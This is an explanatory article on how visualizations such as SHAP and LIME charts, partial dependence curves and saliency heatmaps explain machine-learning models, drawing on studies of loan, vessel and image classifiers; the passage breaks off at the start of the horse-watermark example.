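# The role of visualization in explainable AI

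## What visualization does in explaining AI models

Explainable AI (XAI) is a group of methods that help people understand why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. Most of their output is visual. A visual explanation is any picture, chart or interactive display meant to help someone understand a model or one of its outputs, from a bar chart to a screen of linked views that an analyst can click through.

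A few kinds of visualization are common in explainable AI. Feature attribution gives each input (a column in a table, a word, a pixel) a number for how much it contributed to an output. These numbers are usually drawn as a bar chart, or as a heatmap, also called a saliency map, when they are laid over an image. In feature visualization, an algorithm synthesizes an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a neural network. A projection draws high-dimensional data as points on a plane and aims to place similar items near each other. Visual analytics combines interactive visualization with computation so that a person can explore, test and make changes. Researchers who build visualization tools for developing and understanding machine-learning models call their field VIS4ML.

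### Why a trained model is hard to read

A model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. A training algorithm, rather than a person, creates the procedure by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs for known examples are mostly correct. The German Credit dataset, a standard test case, describes 1,000 credit applicants by 20 attributes, such as age, loan duration and loan purpose, and labels each applicant a good or bad risk. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest of 200 decision trees on this dataset. Each tree is a branching series of tests on an applicant's attributes, and the trees together produce one classification.

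Anyone with access to a model can print out its parameters, but it is hard to work out what they mean. In a neural network, they are mostly weights on the connections between simple units called neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives into a new number, its activation, which the next layer of neurons takes as input. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, attribute the difficulty to the number of parameters, in the millions even then, and to the many nonlinear transformations between input and output. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a user who has every learned parameter of a network and still cannot reasonably interpret them. Language models pose the same problem. *InTraVisTo* (2025) presents a tool for looking inside them, motivated by the difficulty of seeing how low-level data manipulations lead to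 high-level answers.

Models that are supposed to be readable can also be hard to understand. In *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues (2022) give the example of a decision tree with hundreds of nodes, where a person can follow any one branch but cannot take in the whole. They shortened rule-based models by merging similar rules, allowing merged rules to cover some original rules with a different outcome. At the loosest setting, one model went from 109 rules with 818 conditions to 54 rules with 342 conditions. They judged the simplified models still too long to follow easily. Even short rules can be hard to understand, because a specialist may know every term in an accurate rule with three conditions and still have no idea why it should work.

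People often accept explanations that cover less than the whole model. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as the refusal of one loan. A global explanation covers the model's whole logic, and Andrienko and colleagues require that a person be able to follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. Many displays fall between the two. XALIGN, for instance, averages the attributions of applicants with similar values, such as everyone in one band of loan duration. The average describes the group and need not hold for any particular member.

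### From the model to a decision

A visual explanation is the middle step in a chain. A model produces an output, an explanation method computes something about it, a visual encoding turns the result into positions, colours and sizes, and a reader interprets the picture and then acts. *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the early steps similarly: software captures signals from a model, an algorithm quantifies them, and ordinary charting techniques display the result. Each step can go wrong. *Visualization for XAI (Explainable AI)* (Hong, Keim and Fujishiro, 2023), the report of a 2023 research meeting in Japan, warns that every transformation may introduce artifacts, and lists measuring how these artifacts amplify one another as an open challenge.

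An imaginary applicant asks for a large, long-term loan. The random forest classifies her as a bad risk, and the bank refuses her.

The model itself may be wrong. The forest classified 75.67% of 300 test records correctly and misclassified the other 73 applicants. If she resembles one of them, her refusal was a mistake, even if the explanation of it is perfectly accurate.

The choice of explanation method also affects what a visualization shows. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues ran three attribution methods on the same forest. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among contributors, while LIME fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the case. The three methods broadly agree on loan duration and credit amount, with high values pushing most strongly towards "bad risk". They agree less on age. TreeSHAP and LIME show several middle-to-higher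 age bands counting in an applicant's favour, while KernelSHAP gives those bands values much closer to zero. Whether an applicant's age appears to have helped could therefore depend on which method the bank uses.

The drawing itself can also mislead readers. XALIGN colours each band of values by its average attribution and overlays a square sized by the number of the forest's rules that involve that band. A big square does not necessarily mean a big effect, because a split deep in a tree, which hardly any applicant reaches, adds to the count but barely changes the average prediction. The colours can hide effects that cancel out. If half the applicants in a band have an attribution of +0.2 and the other half −0.2, the average is zero and the cell is pale, even though the feature affects the prediction for all of them.

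Readers can misinterpret even a sound visualization. Every credit view in XALIGN shows contributions to the class "bad credit risk", so a positive number counts against the applicant, and a hurried loan officer could easily mistake it for a point in the applicant's favor. The tool was evaluated with only three specialists, using weather data, but the results give some idea of how much readers struggle. All three agreed that they could tell which features drove the predictions, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction"; the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew least about XAI, had the most trouble connecting the rules with the attributions.

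The last step is acting on the explanation. Suppose the officer correctly sees that all three methods attribute the refusal to the loan's duration. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues caution that such agreement does not make the model correct, fair or causally valid. An officer who takes it as confirmation may uphold a bad refusal. An officer who advises the applicant to reapply for a shorter loan is guessing, because an attribution divides up the model's current output and does not predict its output for a new application. Nor does the chart show that a shorter loan would make her more likely to repay. The bank should want appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

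### Faithfulness and comprehension

That example involves both faithfulness and comprehension, and a display can have either without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Comprehension is how correctly a reader understands the explanation, which researchers can measure by asking questions that have right answers.

*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) describes an extreme case in which the explanation is simply the original, unmodified input. It is easy to understand but reveals nothing about the model. In the loan example, the applicant would receive a copy of her own form. At the other extreme, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* considers a complete trace of a prediction by a network with millions of nodes. The trace would be accurate but far too complex to understand, and any simplification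 would make it less faithful. Local methods such as LIME aim to soften this trade-off, since an explanation of a single prediction might be simple and still faithful to the model's behaviour near that one case.

Visual explanations also differ in complexity and faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes saliency maps as complex but more faithful to the model than the output of Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet. It describes the pictures from these two methods, which also trace a network's output back to the pixels, as simple but unfaithful. Simplicity is only a proxy for comprehension, since people can misread a simple picture.

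A clear but unfaithful display is probably more dangerous than an unreadable one, because nobody notices the failure, whereas a reader who can't follow a display at least knows it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises this concern about language models, whose persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a reliance on spurious correlations. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. Hong and colleagues also note that existing evaluations either score the algorithm or study its users, and that the field lacks a unified method that does both.

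### Facilitating and enabling

Researchers describe visualization as facilitating or enabling, without a settled distinction between the two words. The Lamarr Institute's *Towards human-centred Machine Learning* calls visual analytics a "facilitator of the communication between humans and computers". In *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools*, Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024) propose interactive visualization as a "key enabling technology" for interactive software that uses AI models to extend people's abilities while attending to concerns such as fairness and privacy. They also list among its useful properties that it "facilitates user–computer conversations".

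The terms "facilitating" and "enabling" can mark a useful distinction if they are read more strictly than in earlier work. Visualization facilitates explanation when it displays an explanation that another method has already computed and that could be presented in another form. It enables explanation when it lets a person discover something about a model that nobody had asked an algorithm to compute.

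An example from Hoque and colleagues fits the facilitating role. SHAP, an attribution method, shows that a loan was refused mainly because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, not demographic factors. SHAP computes this result before anything is plotted, and a sentence could convey it just as well. A chart adds a modest benefit by making it quicker to compare a dozen contributions.

XALIGN illustrates the enabling role of visualization. For "other installment plans", one of the German Credit attributes, all three attribution methods agreed with one another, but the rules contradicted them. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues compute no measure of agreement, so a person had to find this contradiction by looking at the colours and squares together. A programmer could quickly write a disagreement score, but only after somebody had thought to compare rules with attributions. However, the people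 who spotted the contradiction had built the tool, so the example is weak evidence that a loan officer would spot it.

Whether a visualization is facilitating or enabling depends on how it is used, not on the type of chart. An officer who looks up one cell of the same heatmap to find the effect of a long loan is using it in the facilitating way. Enabling uses carry their own risk because people can see patterns in noise, and no algorithm has computed or tested the patterns they find. Hoque and colleagues advise designers to lay out the data and let users draw their own conclusions. This respects users' judgement, but it also relies more on their interpretation, the step where three specialists already had some difficulty.

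### Three audiences

Hong and colleagues distinguish three groups of readers. Model developers want to understand and improve their algorithms, whatever the application. Data scientists want to know which method suits their dataset. End users want to understand the model's decisions because they are responsible for the consequences, and they care little about the type of model. Hohman and colleagues instead group readers by how much they know about deep learning: developers, model users and non-experts. They note that these groups overlap.

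The end users in the meeting report are people like the loan officer, who needs to decide whether to trust this particular refusal. They don't include the applicant, who has no responsibility for the decision and no say in the choice of model, but has to live with the result and wants a reason she can understand and perhaps contest. She also belongs in the third audience, the people who use a model's outputs or are affected by them. As Andrienko and colleagues describe it, European data-protection law gives individuals a right to explanations of automated decisions that concern them.

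She is also the reader researchers have served least. In 2022, Andrienko and colleagues observed that work on visual analytics for XAI mostly addressed the needs of developers, and had done less even for specialists in the field where a model is used. The proposed remedy is human-centred design, in which designers start from the questions, knowledge and tasks of the people who will use an explanation, and test it with them. Two of the seven experts interviewed by Hoque and colleagues said that providing an explanation may not be enough if its users do not understand it.

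### How the visualization community took up the subject

People visualized neural networks long before the term XAI was in use. Hinton diagrams, which show the strengths of a network's connections, date from the 1980s. Interest in visualization grew sharply after Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a way to project what an image-recognition network had learned back into pictures. The technique also helped with debugging, and Wu and colleagues say it helped win the 2013 ImageNet contest.

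Visualization for explaining AI has had its own workshop, VISxAI, at the IEEE VIS conference since 2018. IEEE VIS scheduled the ninth edition for November 9, 2026, in Boston. The organizers ask for "explainables", interactive articles that show how an AI technique works. According to VISxAI's *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024), the article has to stand on its own, and reviewers may ignore any conventional paper that comes with it. Andrienko and colleagues consider this kind of work better suited to students and the curious public than to specialists who will use a model in practice. In February 2023, a Shonan Meeting of the National Institute of Informatics in Japan brought 13 researchers together for four days. One working group wanted visualization to go beyond explaining finished models and help domain experts understand their data and steer the modelling from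 the start.

Surveys have done much to organize the field. Hohman and colleagues organized the early literature by asking why, who, what, how, when and where. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) categorized 67 papers on visual analytics for deep learning alone. Wu and colleagues, who counted 23 earlier surveys, analysed 128 papers from 2010 to 2024, all from the IEEE VIS conference and its visual-analytics track, and found that output rose markedly after 2016. About 94% of the papers visualize a model's outputs, and about 70% aim to evaluate performance. Fewer papers look at a model's structure or internal states, although those that do have drawn more citations per year than their numbers would suggest. The percentages are approximate because a language model did much of the coding and matched human labels imperfectly,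 but the imbalance is large enough that the main result holds despite these errors.

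## Charts of how much each input contributed

Much of the data used for loans, hiring and medical care is in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each attribute. For this data, a feature attribution is a number for each column, positive if the person's value raised the output and negative if it lowered it. SHAP and LIME, which the loan example used, calculate these numbers differently, and there are several ways to chart them.

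### Dividing an output with Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They defined a class of methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, and proved that only one solution in the class has a certain set of desirable properties. That solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

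φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The second bracket is the change in the output when i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output from adding i, taken over all orderings.

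Suppose a model scores the risk of a bad loan from two facts: the loan is long (A) and the applicant has no savings (B). The score is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.8 with both. A raises the score by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added after B, so its contribution is the average, 0.4. B raises the score by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.3 if it is added after A, so its contribution is 0.2. The two contributions add up to 0.6, the difference between the score with neither fact and the score with both.

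A chart of this result has a bar of 0.4 for A and a bar of 0.2 for B, but it doesn't show that the two inputs interact. On their own, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.1, which would bring the score to only 0.6. The other 0.2 is an interaction that appears only when the loan is long and the applicant has no savings. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) explains that the Shapley value splits whatever a group of inputs contributes jointly into equal shares for its members, so each bar here includes 0.1 of interaction. A different model that scored 0.6 with A alone and 0.4 with B alone would have no interaction but would produce the same chart. The difference matters to an applicant who is thinking of building up savings, which would lower her score by 0.3 in the first model and by 0.2 in the second.

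Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if those models have no interactions between inputs. As a practical check, they suggest training a generalized additive model on the same data. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each input, so it has no interactions. SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset if the additive model is as accurate as the original, but the bars in a SHAP chart probably leave out something important if it is much less accurate.

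Calculating v(S) is also complicated because most models cannot run with a column missing, so the software has to fill the gap. It can insert a fixed reference value, draw values from the whole dataset, or draw only values that are plausible given the columns it has kept. Drawing from the whole dataset may pair a huge loan with a repayment period of two months, and the explanation then depends on the model's output for unrealistic applicants. Drawing only plausible values avoids this, but a column that the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use. The SHAP value of someone's age therefore depends on the method chosen for removing age.

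The formula also takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with every input. The 20 attributes in the German Credit data give more than a million sets. KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. TreeSHAP works only for models made of decision trees and uses their branching structure to compute the values without sampling.

### LIME's local linear fit

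LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies instead on the model being close to linear near the case being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure.

1. Describe the case by yes/no components that a person can understand, such as the presence of a word in an email or, in a table, an age within a certain band.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off components at random.
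3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Select at most K components with Lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors, and fit their coefficients so that the weighted squared errors are as small as possible.

The coefficients are the explanation, and unlike Shapley values, they need not add up to the difference between a starting value and the prediction. Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop.

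Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's bar chart for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person had to look at the weights LIME computed to recognize that the word has nothing to do with atheism and that the classifier would fail outside this dataset.

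Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, acknowledge that no straight line will be faithful to a model that is strongly curved even close to the case, although the software can measure how badly the line fits and report that to the user. They also acknowledge that the yes/no components may be unsuited to the behaviour being explained. They considered the procedure fairly robust to the randomness of the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A plain bar chart of the coefficients does not show this uncertainty.

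### Drawing the numbers

LIME usually displays its results as a bar chart, with positive and negative bars extending in opposite directions from a common line. Readers compare the positions of the bars' ends, one of the easiest visual comparisons to make accurately.

A waterfall plot shows Shapley values as a running total. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that the first bar starts at the average prediction, each later bar starts where the previous one ended, and the last one ends at the prediction being explained. In the loan example, the starting value is 0.2, the bar for B runs from 0.2 to 0.4, and the bar for A runs from 0.4 to 0.8. The reader can follow the total along the axis, but comparing the lengths of the bars is harder because they start in different places. The intermediate stops are also easy to misread. The stop at 0.4 looks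 like the model's score for an applicant with B alone, but that score is 0.3. The standard waterfall also works only for a single output, such as a price or a yes/no probability, because with several classes each feature has several Shapley values.

A force plot puts the same bars in one row. *AcME* (2021) describes the layout, with positive contributions on the left pushing towards negative ones on the right. The plot is compact and gives a quick impression of which side is stronger, but small segments at opposite ends of the row are difficult to compare.

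Waterfall and force plots explain one prediction. A beeswarm plot shows many at once, with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for each person. A dot's horizontal position is the person's SHAP value for that feature, and its colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots that would overlap are spread out vertically, so the row is thicker where many people have similar SHAP values. The reader has to combine position, density and colour. In the loan example, the row for A would have a red cluster at 0.3 for applicants with savings and another at 0.4 for those without. The gap comes from the interaction between A and savings, but the row doesn't show that savings are the cause.

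Colour is the weakest part of the design. People are poor at reading quantities from shades, and the scale only runs from "low" to "high", so readers can't tell from a beeswarm whether risk starts to rise at a loan of 3,000 or 8,000. If both very young and very old applicants have high risk, blue and red dots mix at the same end of the row. Unordered categories, such as the purpose of a loan, have no natural place on the scale. In the standard colours, red means a high feature value in a beeswarm but a positive contribution in a waterfall. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) uses purple to yellow, which avoids this confusion but shows the values no more precisely. A scatter plot with the feature's value on one axis and its SHAP value on the other is more precise, but every feature needs its own chart.

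In large datasets, some dots can also cover others. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) shows a beeswarm in which blue dots hide many red ones on the negative side, so high values of a feature wrongly seem always to raise the prediction. Small groups can disappear in the same way, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against the chart when a clinically important group has very few patients. The order of the rows matters too. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* describes an option to sort features by their largest effect on any one person, which can move up a feature that has a very large effect for a few people but hardly any on average.

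### Curves that show what would change

A ceteris paribus profile shows what the model would output if one feature changed and everything else stayed the same. The reader looks at the height and slope of a line, with the feature's values on the horizontal axis and the model's output on the vertical axis. The refused applicant is likely to ask what her score would be with a shorter loan, and she can read it from this chart.

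An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows the profiles of many people in one chart, and a partial dependence plot shows their average. In the loan example, the line for someone without savings rises from 0.3 to 0.8 as the loan goes from short to long, and the line for someone with savings rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The different slopes show the interaction. If half the applicants have savings, the partial dependence plot has a single line from 0.25 to 0.65, which hides the interaction again.

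These curves can also include impossible cases. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle rental model, where changing the month but not the season produces a July in winter. The tool it presents, also called FINCH, uses only real records. It draws average rentals by hour, then redraws the curve for weekends, then for weekends in winter, and highlights each change. The rush-hour peaks disappear at the weekend step. Each step uses at least the 50 records most similar to the case being explained, so that there is enough data. Using real records means that the curve no longer isolates one feature. In the *Titanic* data, for example, the curve for first-class passengers also reflects any other advantages they had.

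FINCH displays the interactions that SHAP charts leave out, but these interactions are still hard to read. Five machine-learning experts tested FINCH and gave it a high usability score of 82 out of 100, but all five struggled with the view that separates a feature's own effect from its interactions. Only three eventually felt they understood that view.

### Comprehension and trust when the model is biased

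In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested how well ordinary people read these charts and how the charts affected their trust. They ran eleven online surveys with 818 participants, about three-quarters of whom had at most a beginner's knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw one type of chart for seven loan decisions. The model had learned from census data on 48,842 people and used their age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was heavily biased, giving loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. One of the seven scenarios showed a man and a woman side by side who differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan.

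Six of the surveys, with 438 participants, compared existing charts. These included the waterfall, the force plot, LIME's bars, ceteris paribus profiles, ELI5 (a table with coloured rows of contributions) and Anchors (an if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same output). Kaufman and colleagues gave the charts the same feature order and contribution values, following SHAP. The study therefore compares ways of drawing contributions, and LIME's score doesn't measure how well LIME calculates them.

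Comprehension questions asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power and which factors pushed towards yes or no. Participants also rated their trust in the model, for themselves and for other people, and answered questions about whether it was fair. The average scores were:

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bars | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
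| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most when they saw the two charts they understood least. Across individuals, comprehension and trust had a modest but clear negative correlation (−0.28). A statistical model of comprehension, perceived bias and trust suggests that people who could read the chart trusted the model less because they saw that sex was affecting its decisions. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Once the statistical model included perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect of its own on trust.

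The low score for ceteris paribus profiles is a little unfair, because the questions were about the size and direction of each feature's contribution. The profiles are not designed to show these, so readers had to estimate them from how far the lines moved. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding, with a correlation of only 0.33 between how well they thought they understood and how well they did.

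Three further experiments each changed one thing. In the first, Kaufman and colleagues added explicit values that appeared when a participant moved the mouse over the ceteris paribus charts. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. In the second, they kept a clear chart but replaced the model with a slightly less accurate one (0.790 against 0.814) that was constrained to treat the sexes and age groups alike. Perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44.

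The third experiment is the most worrying because it suggests that a company could make people more comfortable with a discriminatory model by cluttering its explanation. The model stayed biased and only the design changed. One version had extra ceteris paribus charts on mouse-over, and the other was simpler, without axes. With the busier version, perceived bias was 0.27 standard deviations lower and trust was 0.20 higher, although comprehension barely differed.

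In this study, clear charts somewhat reduced trust in a model that didn't deserve it, which doesn't mean they reduce trust in general. Whether better comprehension raises trust in a fair model remains open, because participants saw the fair model only with the clear chart. Sex bias is also easy to spot, and a subtler bias might have escaped most participants. Some judged even the fair model discriminatory, apparently because sex and age were among its inputs. Participants trusted the model far more (by 1.26 standard deviations) when they thought it would give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them, and the effects of chart design look small by comparison.

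### How professionals read the charts

In an influential 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists misread such charts and trusted them too much. According to Kaufman and colleagues, practitioners can dismiss suspicious results that should have alarmed them.

Lawyers have a different use for the charts. European data-protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions, which is hard to do without some idea of the reasons for them. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to act as a bank's internal adviser and judge explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The model that refused the loan was a random forest trained on a corrected version of the German Credit data.

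All nine experts saw a global SHAP plot, and most found it of little use. The plot averages attributions over many applicants, so it contained nothing about the customer in question. One expert wrote, "I would need additional training to understand and interpret the explanation". Another suspected that the plot was misleading, because it seemed to imply that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve an applicant's chances.

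Eight experts who saw local SHAP plots of the loan refusal disagreed about how useful they were. Comments ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and two experts said the plots could be misleading. Some thought a customer could still use them to contest a decision, since they at least show where to inquire further, but most considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. An attribution can show that the length of a loan raised the risk score, but not why the bank is allowed to refuse someone on that ground. In the interviews, several experts wanted text alongside the plots, and explanation designers have since developed this idea further with generated text.

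The experts were no happier overall with the alternatives. They found DiCE, which shows altered versions of the applicant that the model would accept, slightly more useful for contesting a decision, but most still thought it unclear for an average customer. Nine respondents are too few for a reliable comparison between methods. Their complaint that the charts are hard to understand is more convincing, because their work concerns automated decisions and they had a short written description beside every chart.

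### When the methods disagree

Two methods can return different numbers for the same model and the same person without either being wrong. In the loan example, LIME's coefficients would be 0.4 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values, if it gave equal weight to all four combinations of A and B. But LIME gives more weight to copies close to the applicant, who has a long loan and no savings, so the copy with neither feature, which is the furthest away, gets the least. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficient for A rises towards 0.5 and the one for B towards 0.3, because each comes to include almost all of the interaction that the Shapley values split in half.

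Versions of SHAP can give different results because they fill in removed columns differently, or because KernelSHAP uses sampling and TreeSHAP doesn't. Rules extracted from a forest instead show where the model divides people into groups. These differences grow with strong interactions, sharp thresholds or little data, and a bank that runs only one method won't see them.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026) compared the methods side by side in *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*. Their random forest classified the movements of fishing vessels as forward movement, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring, with an accuracy of 0.97. They extracted 9,515 rules from its 100 trees and drew them as squares over heatmaps of TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME values, a design that XALIGN later adopted. High speed indicated forward movement in all the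 methods, but the results differed for curvature, a measure of how much a vessel turns. Low curvature counted against forward movement in TreeSHAP but in favor of it in KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules.

A vessel moving forward in a straight line should have low curvature, so Kathirgamanathan and colleagues consider the majority more consistent with physical reality. They suggest that TreeSHAP may have captured a complex interaction. But an expert's knowledge of how vessels move does not show how the model classifies them. If the forest has learned something odd about curvature, the method that looks wrong to an expert could be the faithful one, and rejecting it in favor of the majority would hide a fault in the model. The disagreement is most useful as a reason to examine the vessels concerned.

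In the credit data, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues use XALIGN to sort patterns by how much support they have. Savings below 100 Deutschmarks count towards "bad risk" in all three attribution methods, and many rules involve them. An overdrawn checking account also counts towards "bad risk" in all three, but the rules don't link it strongly to either outcome. Surprisingly, a record of repaying all earlier credit as agreed counts towards "bad risk" in all three as well, though very few rules support this. A loan officer who saw only a SHAP chart could not tell these cases apart, but seeing the displays side by side would show her which claims to check before repeating them to a customer.

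There is little evidence that people benefit from this. The vessel study is a single case that the tool's designers worked through, with no user test. XALIGN's evaluation with three specialists had no comparison group using a single method or a plain table. All three predicted that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Nobody has tested whether users find more real faults with it, or whether correcting the data or the rules in response improves the model. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues link the specialists' uncertainty about why a model made a prediction to interactions between features, which XALIGN does not yet display.

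## Heatmaps over images

A bar chart can list attributions for the columns of a table, but it doesn't work well for the pixels of an image. A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a reader. A saliency map therefore shows each attribution at its pixel's position in the image, so the reader can see what the bright areas cover. Heatmaps are quick to read, but the reader has to do much of the explaining by deciding whether a bright area means "the ears" or "the snow".

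### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

An image classifier computes a score, S, for every class it has learned. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, ∂S/∂x, the rate at which one class's score changes when a pixel value x changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, from the score to the image, computes the gradient for every pixel.

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. In a linear model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every image, so a pixel whose value is zero can have a large gradient even though it adds nothing to the score. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that plays the Atari game Breakout. The gradient was strongest around the ball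 rather than on it, because a ball in those places would have changed the network's output most.

Several methods try to measure contributions instead. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a gradual change from a baseline image, usually black, to the real photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer and finally among the pixels, whose shares add up to the score. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values during the backward pass, which produces crisp pictures.

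Grad-CAM works with larger areas. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly the filter responded in each part. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the calculation in two steps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

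heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells in it. The first line averages the gradient over the cells, which gives each feature map a single weight. The weight is positive if a stronger response raises the class's score and negative if it lowers the score. The second line adds up the weighted feature maps and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

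Suppose the class is "husky" and the last layer has only two feature maps, each with four cells. One responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 1. The other responds to grass and has a weight of −0.5.

| Part of the image | Ears (weight 1) | Grass (weight −0.5) | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
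| Bottom right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap highlights only the top-left cell. The other three cells look the same, but for different reasons. At the bottom left, neither filter responded. At the bottom right, the ears raised the score for "husky" and the grass lowered it by the same amount. At the top right, the grass lowered the score, but the heatmap doesn't show this evidence against the class. Someone looking at it would reasonably think that the grass played no part.

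### How the drawing changes the picture

Grad-CAM discards negative values before drawing the heatmap. Software for other methods often keeps them but draws only their absolute size, so in a heatmap for "husky", grass that counts against the label looks as if it supports it. A diverging colour scale, with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones, avoids both problems.

The software then usually stretches the values so that the largest gets the brightest colour. If every number in the example were a thousand times smaller, the picture would look the same. Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for the black baseline. When Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, this sum fell to nearly zero, but the rescaled pictures still used the full range of brightness. Readers therefore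 can't tell from two rescaled heatmaps which one shows the stronger evidence.

A Grad-CAM grid is much coarser than the photograph, so the software has to enlarge it, typically by blending neighbouring cells. In the example, blending would spread the glow over the ears into the quarter of the image that contains only grass. The soft edge of the glow comes from the blending and does not show the outline of what the network used.

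Gradient maps, by contrast, are finely speckled, which makes them hard to read. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their maps. The averaged map is easier to read, but it describes the noisy copies rather than the image the network classified.

Colour and thresholds also affect how strong the evidence in a heatmap looks. Lapuschkin and colleagues used gamma correction, a standard way to adjust contrast, to make some of their heatmaps more readable. Taking the square root of every scaled value, for example, lifts a pixel from 25% of the maximum to 50%, so weak evidence looks stronger. A threshold that keeps the top 10% of pixels will highlight a tenth of every image, even when no pixel mattered much.

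### The watermark on the horse photographs

The best-known success of heatmaps comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarize the local patterns in an image statistically. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The two classifiers recognized horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

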